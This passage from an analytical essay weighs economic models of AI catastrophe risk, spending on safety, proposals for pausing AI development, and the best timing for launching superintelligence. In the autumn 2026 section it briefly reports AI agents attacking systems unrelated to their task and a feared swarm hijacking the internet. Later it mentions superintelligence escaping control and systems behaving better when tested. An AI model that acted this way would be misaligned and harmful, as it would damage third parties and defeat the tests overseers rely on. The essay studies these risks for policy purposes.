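Their proposal extends an exercise that American insurers already carry out. Under a law on terrorism insurance, the government sends them an invented attack and asks what it would cost them. In one, a car bomb containing 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium explodes at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, and the wind carries the caesium about 10 kilometres to the northeast. Carpenter and colleagues want teams to do this regularly for AI, in six steps:

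1. An agency writes a detailed story of a catastrophe.
2. Underwriters, who price risks for insurers, estimate its probability and the damage.
3. They also revise their estimates in light of real events.
4. The agency combines everything into a running estimate of the total risk.
5. It publishes the story and the estimate.
6. It writes a new story, and the process repeats.

The running estimate adds up the expected losses from disasters that have happened and from those that somebody has imagined. Suppose a story describes an attack that would cause $400 billion in damage and that underwriters expect once in 200 years. Including the attack adds $2 billion a year to the expected loss. An analyst who relied on history, and had a one-in-four chance of thinking of the attack without the story, would underestimate the yearly loss by $1.5 billion on average.

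This avoids the main fault of minimax regret, which is that any adviser could raise spending by imagining something worse. Here a far-fetched story adds almost nothing if the underwriters give it a tiny probability. Carpenter and colleagues therefore want the people who write the stories kept apart from those who price them, so that sceptical readers judge the vivid stories. They admit that if the underwriters are over-anxious too, one exaggerated estimate could lead a regulator to ban or delay AI without good reason, especially in the early rounds.

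They also give a rule for when to stop commissioning stories. The agency should commission another only if its expected benefits, such as better estimates and ideas for preventing the disaster, exceed the cost of writing and pricing it.

The Atlanta exercise is a weaker precedent than it seems, because insurers estimate only the damage from an attack, not its probability. Underwriters know a great deal about the cost of contaminated buildings, but it is unclear why they would know how likely a new kind of AI attack is. Carpenter and colleagues assume that errors in the damage estimates cancel out on average. If all the underwriters share a bias, more rounds will not remove it, and no real catastrophe will correct it until it is too late. Precise stories are also a problem, because the chance of an attack on one corner on one morning is practically zero. Each story therefore has to represent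 a whole class of attacks, and somebody has to decide how broad that class is.

Even so, the process would probably improve on surveys that ask for a single number. People have to write down what they fear, and a detailed story shows where someone could intervene. In one example, a terrorist uses AI to help make a nerve agent and spreads it on the New York subway. The terrorist has to get into a laboratory, which the authorities could watch.

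### Jones's model of spending on AI risk

A government that accepts even a rough probability of catastrophe can calculate how much to spend on reducing it. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, begins with Covid-19. The United States gave up economic activity worth about 4% of a year's GDP, or about $3,400 per person, to limit a disease with a mortality risk of about 0.3%. At $10 million per life, removing a 0.3% risk of death is worth $30,000 per person, so the sacrifice was worthwhile if it prevented at least a ninth of the deaths.

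A 1% risk of extinction is worth $100,000 per person to remove, which is more than a year's GDP per person. This counts only people who are alive now. How much to spend also depends on what the money achieves, and Jones derives a simple formula:

share of income spent ÷ share consumed = effectiveness × risk × value of life

- Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones takes 0.01 as a low figure, meaning that 1% more spending lowers the risk by a hundredth of 1% of its current level.
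- The risk is the chance of extinction, for which Jones uses 1%.
- The value of life is $10 million divided by yearly consumption of $56,000 per person, or about 180.

Multiplying these gives 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, which Jones treats as a lower bound. The value of life represents the severity. If the risk were a thousand times smaller, that value would still be 180, but the result would fall to 0.0018%.

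The full model applies the general stopping rule to a curve like the laboratory's and adds a floor below which spending cannot lower the risk. In the baseline case, the risk is 1%, half of it is removable, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The danger comes after ten years, and society can spend on reducing the risk in each of those years.

| Case | Best spending, share of GDP per year | Risk that remains |
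|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Better protection can reduce the best amount to spend, as in the 80% row, because less spending is needed to achieve the same reduction in risk. The best amount is zero if the risk is 0.1%, or if either the removable share or the effectiveness of spending is a fifth of its baseline value.

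Jones then ran the model 10 million times with random inputs, drawing the risk uniformly from 0% to 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year across the runs. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of them and zero in 33%. When the risk could be as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%.

These figures come from version 0.5 of the paper, dated March 2025. The abstract of the published version, chapter 16 of *The Economics of Transformative AI* (2025), repeats the conclusion that spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified in most of the cases considered. Jones became slightly more cautious between drafts. In version 0.2, from January, he called spending at least 1.8% of GDP "likely optimal", while in version 0.5 he wrote that it "could be optimal".

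### Checking the cost

The baseline result fails a simple check against Jones's own figures. With GDP of $85,000 per person, spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person. It would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%, a reduction worth about $33,000 per person at $10 million per life. Even eliminating the risk would be worth only $100,000 per person.

The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. The model counts ten years of protection as the benefit but only one year of spending as the cost. The lower bound of 1.8% is right if the spending lasts a single year. If society has to keep paying for ten years, the bound falls to 0.18% a year.

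Counting all ten years of cost means the risk must be ten times higher to justify the same yearly spending. The best amount is then 8.3% of GDP at a risk of 5%, 15.8% at 10%, and zero at the baseline risk of 1%. The result depends heavily on how effective the spending is, and Jones's baseline for that is a guess, so the zero at baseline doesn't show that spending on AI safety is wasteful.

The next table shows how much that guess matters. It uses Jones's equation, includes all ten years of cost, and keeps his assumption that half of the risk is removable.

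| Share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove | Lowest extinction risk at which any spending pays |
|---|---|
| 5% | 32% |
| 20% | 7.3% |
| 50% | 2.4% |
| 80% | 1.0% |
| 99% | 0.36% |

The break-even risk varies by a factor of about 90, nearly as large as the gap between the concerned and sceptical groups. Nobody has evidence that shows which row is right. Jones drew effectiveness evenly from between 0% and 99%, so the average run assumed that spending a year's GDP would remove about half of the removable risk. A different range would have given a different average even if nobody's view of AI had changed.

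The curve may also be wrong about small budgets. It ties the effect of the first dollar to the effect of spending a whole year's GDP, although the first measures may be much cheaper and more effective than later ones. If all American lives together are valued at about $3,000 trillion, a $1 billion programme pays for itself if it lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 3 million. Jones's baseline curve implies a reduction of only about 1 in 8 million. Whether the first billion is worth spending therefore depends on a difference in risk reduction that nobody can measure directly.

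We can still draw some conclusions from the model. To justify its cost, a $1 billion programme needs to remove only one part in 30,000 of a 1% total risk, which a competent programme could plausibly do, but it would have to remove a third of a one-in-a-million risk, which is much harder to believe. With a 1% risk and a value of $10 million per life, even a perfect remedy would be worth no more than about 12% of GDP a year for ten years. If the risk is high enough and the spending reduces it effectively, large spending can be justified without any concern for distant future generations. But people who agree on all of this may still disagree about whether to spend 0.01% of GDP or 5%.

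### How much risk is worth taking for faster growth

Jones had already asked the reverse question in *The AI Dilemma* (2024). If AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone, how large a risk should people accept? Jones found, and described as surprising, that relatively large risks can be worth taking if AI also reduces mortality.

A simple calculation shows why, and why the answer depends on risk aversion. Suppose people have 40 years left on average, value a year of life at 4.5 times a year's consumption, and care about the future as much as the present. Without AI, growth is 2% a year. The table gives the largest extinction risk they should accept to raise growth to 10% a year, and the largest they should accept if AI also halves their yearly chance of dying.

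| Risk-aversion coefficient | Faster growth only | Faster growth and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 79% |
| 2 | 7% | 54% |
| 3 | 3% | 52% |

Risk-averse people gain little from becoming much richer, so they would accept very little risk for growth alone. But an extra year of life keeps its value however rich they are, so even the most cautious group would accept a large risk to halve mortality.

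The startling numbers in the last column hold only if the medical benefit is certain. If AI had only a one-in-ten chance of halving mortality, the acceptable risk in the middle row would fall from 54% to about 15%. People who oppose restrictions on AI because it might cure diseases therefore need a probability for that benefit, just as people who fear extinction need one for extinction. The calculation also leaves out future generations, who would lose everything if humanity went extinct. And it compares taking the gamble now only with never having the technology, although people might be able to wait and take a smaller risk later.

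## Calls for an AI pause and the conditions for ending it

Supporters of an AI pause want to wait until developing AI is less risky. Waiting can be a good plan only if the risk falls enough in the meantime to make up for what people lose by waiting.

Most proposals say when the pause should end. Such a condition limits the length of a pause only if people can meet it. Even then, it does not show that the benefits of waiting outweigh the harms, as a stopping rule should. For example, if a government banned a painkiller until chemists could make it without side effects, and they never managed it, the ban would be permanent. A six-month ban would end, but patients might have gone without the drug for nothing.

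### Six months, proof or consensus

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of new technology, published an open letter. Its signatories asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They asked whether society should risk losing control of its civilisation, but did not estimate the risk. They wanted companies and outside experts to use the pause to write shared safety rules. They set no maximum length for the pause, and said companies should build powerful systems only when confident that the risks would be manageable.

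The proposed pause was short, so it would have sacrificed little, but its benefit is less clear. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the idea made little sense at the time. The models of 2023 were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks, so he thinks slowing down to study their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He could share all the signatories' fears and still object, because his objection is about how much a six-month pause would have reduced the likelihood of what they feared.

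The campaign group PauseAI (2024) wants a treaty under which companies could train general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 only if their safety "can be guaranteed". It accepts that nobody may ever learn how to make such systems reliably pursue human goals, and says that in that case nobody should ever train them. PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* describes a pause of "indeterminate length" and gives two different conditions for ending it: a "good enough consensus" that people know how to build safe AI, and the ability to build AI that is provably safe. Scientists might reach a consensus without a proof. A proof would require a mathematically precise definition of "safe", which may be impossible for a system that acts in the whole world.

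PauseAI does not say how likely a catastrophe is, only that the chance is already large enough to justify a pause. It agrees that the risks have to be weighed against the downsides of pausing. But it also borrows a rule from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that people facing an uncertain deadline should act as if it will fall on the earliest possible date. This is good advice for a student who does not know the date of an exam, because studying early has few downsides. Applied to a pause with large downsides, the rule amounts to maximin applied to dates, since even a tiny chance of a catastrophe next month would require everyone to stop now. The rule can also be used to argue against a pause, since a patient who does not know how long she has left would plan for the shortest time and demand the fastest possible progress towards a cure.

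In October 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, AI much smarter than people at every mental task. The prohibition would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that superintelligence could be developed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The scientific condition would be easier to meet than a demand for proof. The public condition is democratic, since everyone would bear the risk, but it could keep the prohibition in place long after the danger had passed. Many people still distrust genetically modified food, decades after scientific academies judged the approved varieties to be as safe as ordinary crops.

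### What a prohibition would involve

The statement was very short. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, supplied many of the details it left out. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and would approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. The ban would stop companies from training new models even at that scale, though people could go on using existing ones. Nobody could keep more than 16 leading AI chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

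The coalition would also restrict research, because better algorithms reduce the computation needed to train a system with a given ability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that this amount falls threefold each year. At that rate, a system that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, and a company could then train it without monitoring.

Unlike the letter and the statement, this proposal gives a likelihood. Scher and colleagues say many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10%, and they call that risk unacceptable. They point out that governments impose strict rules on nuclear power to prevent accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. This is a fair comparison of expected losses. With a world population of 8.2 billion, a 10% chance of extinction is an expected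 loss of 820 million lives, which would justify a very expensive remedy if it worked.

Worst-case reasoning does not determine how long a pause should last. Scher and colleagues think that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, so they want governments to prepare for one that lasts decades. They also write that world leaders should weigh the risks and benefits of different lengths. That would be a stopping rule, but they do not attempt the calculation. Not knowing how hard the problem is gives governments a good reason to sign an agreement that can last for decades, but it does not show that the twentieth year of a pause would be worth as much as the first.

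The proposed conditions for lifting the restrictions include a record of several years of solving alignment problems, a consensus that the methods work, and strong controls on misuse. Governments might add solutions to unemployment and to the concentration of power. Each condition could be met, but every addition makes a long pause more likely. If five independent conditions each had an 80% chance of being met within 20 years, the chance of meeting all five in that time would be only 33%. The required record may also be hard to build while researchers are barred from training the more powerful systems that the methods are supposed to control.

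Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would give up useful AI, end the American lead, hurt industry and financial markets, risk leaking secrets during inspections, and give governments powers they could abuse. They judge that racing towards superintelligence is worse. That judgment is plausible if the risk from racing is 10%, but it would be much harder to defend if the risk were 0.1%.

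### Arguments from precaution

Many supporters of a pause put the burden of proof on developers, as the World Charter for Nature does for new activities. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that someone helping to build a thing that might kill everyone needs "a damn good reason" to keep going. This seems right as a rule about who should explain themselves. But "might" could mean a chance of any size, so the rule does not settle how good the reason has to be.

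Rawls's conditions for maximin offer a more careful argument, but a pause meets only some of them. Nobody has reliable probabilities for an AI catastrophe, and nobody could accept extinction. However, the cautious option must also guarantee a tolerable result, which a pause cannot do if a rival or a secret project keeps building. People must also care little about what they give up, but someone dying of a disease that AI might cure would care a great deal.

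Existing law usually attaches more conditions to precaution than campaigners do. The European Commission's 2000 communication on the precautionary principle says that precautions should be proportionate, follow an examination of the costs and benefits of acting and not acting, and remain open to review as evidence arrives. World Trade Organization rules on food safety let a government restrict a product provisionally when the evidence is insufficient, but require it to look for the missing evidence and review the restriction within a reasonable time. An AI pause designed this way would include a research programme and review dates. At each review, officials would still need some idea of the remaining risk to decide whether to continue the pause.

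### Could a temporary pause become permanent?

Matthew Barnett, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, argued in a 2023 online debate that a pause might become indefinite, which would probably be bad. He observed that moratoriums on technology tend either to end quickly or to become lasting bans. Biologists suspended some experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974 and resumed them soon after agreeing on safety rules, while bans on human cloning continue with no expected end. Barnett also thought that an indefinite pause would need a powerful global authority to enforce it, and that people alive today would lose the benefits of faster progress.

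The estimate that algorithms become three times more efficient each year supports his point about enforcement, since inspectors would have to search for smaller and smaller clusters of chips. The examples of past moratoriums are weaker evidence because there are few of them, and human cloning had far less money behind it than AI has.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, describes how a pause could go on forever even if everyone intended to end it. Governments could postpone the launch each time its date arrives, like a swimmer who has decided to get into cold water but keeps waiting another minute. This could happen even if nobody is inconsistent. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, they may always have good reasons of their own to wait a few more decades, and by then a new group with the same reasons will have replaced them. Bostrom thinks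 competition would probably prevent endless delay, but worries more about it under a single dominant power or an international body with wide discretion.

PauseAI replies that the conditions for resuming should be clear from the start, and that it would ban only the largest general models. Clear conditions would help prevent endless postponement only if someone can meet them. A treaty could instead expire on a fixed date unless governments renewed it. Barnett's argument also has some internal tension, because a pause that needs ever stronger enforcement may be more likely to collapse than to last forever.

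A permanent pause is also a worst case, so its likelihood and severity matter too. Suppose a pause would lower the chance of extinction by 2 percentage points but had a 5% chance of becoming permanent. Ignoring other harms, it would be worthwhile if a permanent pause were less than 40% as bad as extinction. On Bostrom's figures, superintelligence would raise the average remaining life from 40 years to 1,400, so people alive today would lose 97% as many years of life from a permanent pause as from extinction. Someone who expects life without superintelligence to continue much as it is now for many generations would put the figure far lower. People can therefore agree on every probability and still disagree about the pause.

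### Pauses triggered by measured capabilities

Some participants in the 2023 debate preferred a conditional pause, which starts only when tests show that a model has a dangerous ability, such as helping a terrorist make a biological weapon. This would avoid stopping too early, when researchers have little to study. If no such ability appears, no development is delayed. Governments and companies may also agree more easily to a pause that has not started yet.

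Scher and colleagues object that nobody can reliably predict when dangerous abilities will appear, and that the world needs to stop before anyone trains a dangerous system. Once such a system exists, governments have to control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains new ones. This is a serious problem for triggers that depend on testing finished models. A company could set its trigger well below the danger level, but it would then need some idea of how far away the danger is.

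Using a test to trigger a pause doesn't remove the need to estimate how likely models are to be dangerous. Suppose the test catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. If 1% of new models are dangerous, only about 8% of flagged models are dangerous. If 20% of new models are dangerous, about 69% of flagged models are. The same test result would justify a much longer pause in the second case.

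A trigger also determines only when a pause begins, so companies would need another test to decide when to resume. Their choice would depend on how much risk they were willing to accept.

### The dispute of autumn 2026

By the autumn of 2026, the heads of two leading AI companies were asking for limits on their own industry. Amodei gave two reasons in September. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

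This worst case is more useful than most because it has a precedent, a mechanism, a date and a rough size, but it still lacks a probability. Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the rate of progress, and that governments seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states. He thought "an extra year or two" before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well.

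On 30 November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable" but proposed laws to slow it down. One would make companies wait, initially 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable new model to improve later models. Anthropic would try a 14-day version voluntarily. It had also delayed its next model's pretraining (the long first stage of learning from huge amounts of data) by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident had prompted the delay. It was mainly meant to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and Amodei said he would extend it if necessary. He called six weeks "very substantial", since American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another.

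The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much time these measures would gain. Lifland (2026) gives the median figures in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*.

| Measure | Delay before AI can do all AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period for every new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day waiting period for every new model | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

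The six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by an estimated median of 2 to 3 days, because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Amodei and Lifland could both be right about the delay, since Amodei is describing how far it sets Anthropic back in the race and Lifland is describing how much time the world gains. The world could also benefit if the delay keeps the model from being stolen. But these measures, even with the waiting period Amodei would like to see in law, fall far short of the extra year or two he wanted.

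Lifland thinks that even a year or two would not be enough, because making the risk very small would take many years. That is much longer than the American lead over China, so he thinks it probably requires an international agreement. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China is determined to race whatever happens, he wants the United States to resume, as slowly as it can without losing. Under this plan, the pause can end even if nobody solves alignment, because negotiators can find out whether a deal is available.

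The main disagreement is about how fast safety research reduces the risk. Suppose the risk today is 20%. If every year of work halves it, it falls to 5% after two years and 1% after a little over four. If every year removes only a tenth of it, it is still 16% after two years and takes about 28 years to reach 1%. Amodei's "year or two" makes sense at the faster rate and Lifland's "many years" at the slower one. Neither writer gives good evidence for a particular rate. Mowshowitz (2026) writes of Amodei's claim that careful management can make the risks small, "He doesn't try to argue with this so much as assert it" (*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

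Amodei has also described the size of the risk in different ways. According to Scher and colleagues, he has put the chance that something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10–25%. Nate Soares (writing as So8res, 2026) reports in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* that when a television interviewer asked Amodei in September whether AI could kill everyone, Amodei said the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". Both may be his honest view, but someone who heard only the interview could not have guessed the 10–25% estimate.

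### OpenAI's limits and Häggström's call to stop

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day as Amodei's second essay. It says that the need to keep people in control is a reason both to continue building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes compared with people. The proposal would set "evolving limits" on that gap and require developers to demonstrate "sufficient safeguards" before passing each capability threshold. OpenAI wants AI companies to agree on the limits together, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

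The suggested metric is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower numbers meaning better prediction. A perplexity of 10 means the model's average uncertainty about the next word is equivalent to a choice among ten equally likely words. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed it a week earlier as a shared measure for the industry, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*.

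The education technologist Stephen Downes (2026), in a commentary on *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh if the companies define "sufficient" strictly and let outsiders check, but until they do, his criticism has merit. An evolving limit does not determine when progress must stop. Perplexity also measures ability, not danger, so two models with the same score could carry very different risks. Someone would have to estimate how risk rises with the score before knowing where to set a threshold or which safeguards to require.

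The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström wants AI companies to stop. He compared Amodei's first essay to a plan to slow a car from 90 km/h to 50 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver needs to stop. After the second essay, Häggström (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that 85 km/h would have been more accurate than 50. He calculated that if the point of no return is six model generations away, a 14-day wait for each would add 6 × 14 = 84 days. This figure is probably generous, because he assumed that nothing else advances during each wait. The AI Futures Project expects the same policy to add two to four weeks.

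Häggström's metaphor works because the driver knows the canyon is near and loses almost nothing by stopping. The choice would be harder if the canyon might be 1,000 km away and a passenger were dying in the back. Häggström does have a view about likelihood, since he thinks extinction is the likely result of Amodei's plan. He also holds that anyone on track to destroy the world should unconditionally take any chance to delay it. That seems right for someone who really is on track to do so, but he and Amodei disagree about whether Anthropic is.

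People also disagree about whether one company should stop alone, a strategy its supporters call SURA ("stop unilaterally, raise awareness"). Scott Alexander, the blogger who criticised Cowen, supports a global pause but opposes making SURA the main strategy. He wants to keep open a "plan C", in which careful companies build dangerous AI first, use their lead to make it safer, and release it just before less careful rivals release theirs. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) replies that this amounts to the same plan as an openly nationalist race. In both, people who believe that AI is dangerous and that they are the good guys conclude that they should go faster. Every competitor can reason this way, and if they all do, they all speed up.

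Plan C also requires a lead that the developer can use up. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, estimates that Anthropic may end up with a lead of less than a month. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a more limited pause. One company would stop its capabilities research, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if nobody followed. The company can certainly meet this end condition. It would lose only the ground given up while waiting to see whether others followed, so even a modest chance that they would could justify the pause.

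### The opponents' worst cases

Opponents of a pause also cite worst cases. Amodei says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. That would be a terrible outcome if it gave them permanent control over everyone else, but he does not say how much a pause would raise the probability of it. Suppose such control would be half as bad as extinction. A pause that lowered the chance of extinction by 2 percentage points would then be worthwhile if it raised the chance of authoritarian control by less than 4 points.

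How much a pause would raise the chance of China winning depends on its length. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. A pause of a few days or weeks would barely change who wins, but China could take the lead during one of several years. The risk of losing to China is therefore a much stronger argument against a long pause by one country than against a short one. It has little force against a pause that China also observes, if each side can check on the other. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the United States has other ways to slow China down and a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions.

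Racing also helps only if the winner can control the superintelligence it builds. If superintelligence would probably escape anyone's control, it matters much less who builds it first. A race could also lead to tyranny, since Scher and colleagues expect that between one and ten people might control a private company's superintelligence. Bostrom fears that the means of enforcing a pause could lead to tyranny instead. Because tyranny could result from either racing or pausing, this worst case alone is not enough to choose between them.

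The other common worst case is that cures come too late. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Bostrom notes that 170,000 people die every day. The next table shows how much a delay would have to lower the chance of extinction for the lives saved to equal the lives lost by waiting, given a world population of 8.2 billion. It assumes that superintelligence would prevent every death from the day it arrives, which strongly favours the opponents of a pause.

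| Delay | Deaths during the delay | Fall in extinction risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 510,000 | 0.006 percentage points |
| 6 months | 31 million | 0.4 |
| 2 years | 124 million | 1.5 |
| 10 years | 620 million | 7.6 |
| 30 years | 1.9 billion | 23 |

Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could not justify a ten-year pause by this calculation, because even eliminating the risk would not save enough lives. If superintelligence would prevent only one in ten of the deaths, every figure in the last column falls to a tenth, and the same pause would need to lower the risk by only 0.8 percentage points. The delay to cures is a good reason to keep a pause short when the risk is small, but not to reject every pause. The calculation includes only people alive now, and it counts a 90-year-old's death the same as a child's.

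### Models of the best delay

Bostrom turns this trade-off into a stopping rule. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is fatal if untreated. The patient may do better to wait for a more skilful surgeon but could die in the meantime. In his model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 after a successful launch, because everyone then keeps the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If the only choice were to launch now or never, living people would gain expected years of life as long as the chance of extinction was below 97%.

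The 97% depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%. If it had a 1% chance of delivering the full 1,400 years and otherwise changed nothing, the limit would still be 25%, because Bostrom's simplest model values every extra year equally.

When waiting is possible, the best delay *t* in years is

*t* = (1/*r*) · ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

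Here *p* is the chance that a launch today would kill everyone, and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The yearly risk of dying is *m*₀ before a successful launch (1 in 40) and *m*₁ afterwards (1 in 1,400). If the formula gives a negative number, people should launch at once. These are some of the results in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk today 5% | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 95% |
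|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years* |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

*The formula gives about 31 years here, not 14.3. The published table also lists 14.3 years for a risk of 80%, where that figure matches the formula, so this entry looks like a copying error.

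Extinction is equally bad in every cell of the table, but the best delay ranges from zero to decades. Very slow safety progress favours an early launch because waiting achieves little, while very fast progress favours a short wait because the safety work is soon finished.

The formula also implies that people should end the pause and launch once the remaining risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*), whatever the initial risk was. If safety work removes 10% of the risk each year, that level is 18.6%. At that point, waiting another year would lower the risk from the launch by about 2 percentage points, but about 2% of people would die that year and miss benefits they would otherwise have received. If safety work halves the risk each year, the level is 3.4%.

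Most readers will think it reckless to launch with an 18.6% chance of killing everyone. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the accelerationist position abhorrent in present circumstances. Much of the result comes from how the model treats ordinary deaths. It assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, because that gives an average of 40 more years of life. But 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.76% a year, since most people now alive will die decades from now. With that rate, the launch level falls from 18.6% to about 6%, and the best delay for a 20% risk rises from 8 months to about 11 years. The true delay is somewhat shorter, but still years, because today's population will die at a higher rate as it ages.

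Bostrom's other assumptions also change the delay. These results are for safety work that removes 10% of the risk each year, and each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Assumption | Best delay if the risk today is 20% | Best delay if the risk today is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| All future years count equally | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| People value each later year 3% less | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
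| Life after a successful launch is twice as good | Launch now | 6.7 years |
| Each extra year of life is worth a little less than the last | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Changing whose lives count makes the largest difference. Bostrom considers only people alive now and leaves future generations for later work. If the aim is for humanity to survive, ordinary deaths no longer count against waiting, and the main danger of delay is that something else may destroy humanity first. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, concludes that delay tends to reduce the total risk if the risk from AI is high compared with the sum of the others, and to increase it otherwise. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighed the same two dangers and was surprised how easily it could be rational to accept an AI risk of a few percent.

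Suppose the risk from AI is 20% and falls by a tenth of its value each year, and a successful launch would remove all other threats to humanity's survival. If those threats add up to 1% a year, humanity has the best chance of surviving if it waits about 8 years. If they add up to 0.1% a year, it should wait about 29 years. People who want a pause of several decades can defend it this way, but only if they estimate both the risk from AI and the other risks.

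These calculations all assume that safety improves at a steady rate. Bostrom thinks it would improve fastest just after developers have a system ready to launch, because they could then study the system itself. He therefore favours moving quickly until that point and pausing briefly afterwards, usually for months or a few years. This is the opposite of Lifland's plan to pause as soon as possible. Bostrom's approach is riskier if a system can escape or be stolen before launch, or if competition leaves no time for the pause.

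Bostrom's last model replaces the fixed date with tests. Developers begin by treating seven levels of risk as equally likely: 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% and 99%, which average 50%. He assumes that a system's chance of failing each test equals its chance of causing a catastrophe. One passed test lowers the average estimate from 50% to about 20%, and a second lowers it to about 12%, without counting any improvement in the system. One failure raises it from 50% to about 80%. Developers launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. Real tests may be much less informative, particularly if a system behaves better when it is being tested. The tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to launch after a pass and keep waiting after a failure.

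## How strong AI safeguards should be

A company that releases AI models has to decide how strong the safeguards on each one should be. Older industries faced the same decision about dangerous machinery, and some wrote down how much protection is enough.

### Limits, gross disproportion and design-basis accidents

Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety, published numerical limits on risk in 2001. It treats a yearly chance of death above 1 in 1,000 as intolerable for a worker, and above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for a member of the public. It regards a yearly chance below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. For accidents that kill 50 or more people at a single industrial site, it proposed a limit of one accident every 5,000 years.

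Under the second set of likelihoods for the city with three dangers, the dam would exceed such a limit because it would kill 10,000 people about once in 1,000 years, while the chemical plant, with a disaster once in 10,000 years, would stay within it. Officials who use such limits need to estimate likelihoods, but only accurately enough to tell whether a danger exceeds the limit.

When a risk is neither intolerable nor broadly acceptable, British employers must reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable. Under the test from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), an employer may refuse a further precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. The law doesn't set a threshold for gross disproportion, but regulators have used factors from about 2 to 10, with higher factors for larger risks.

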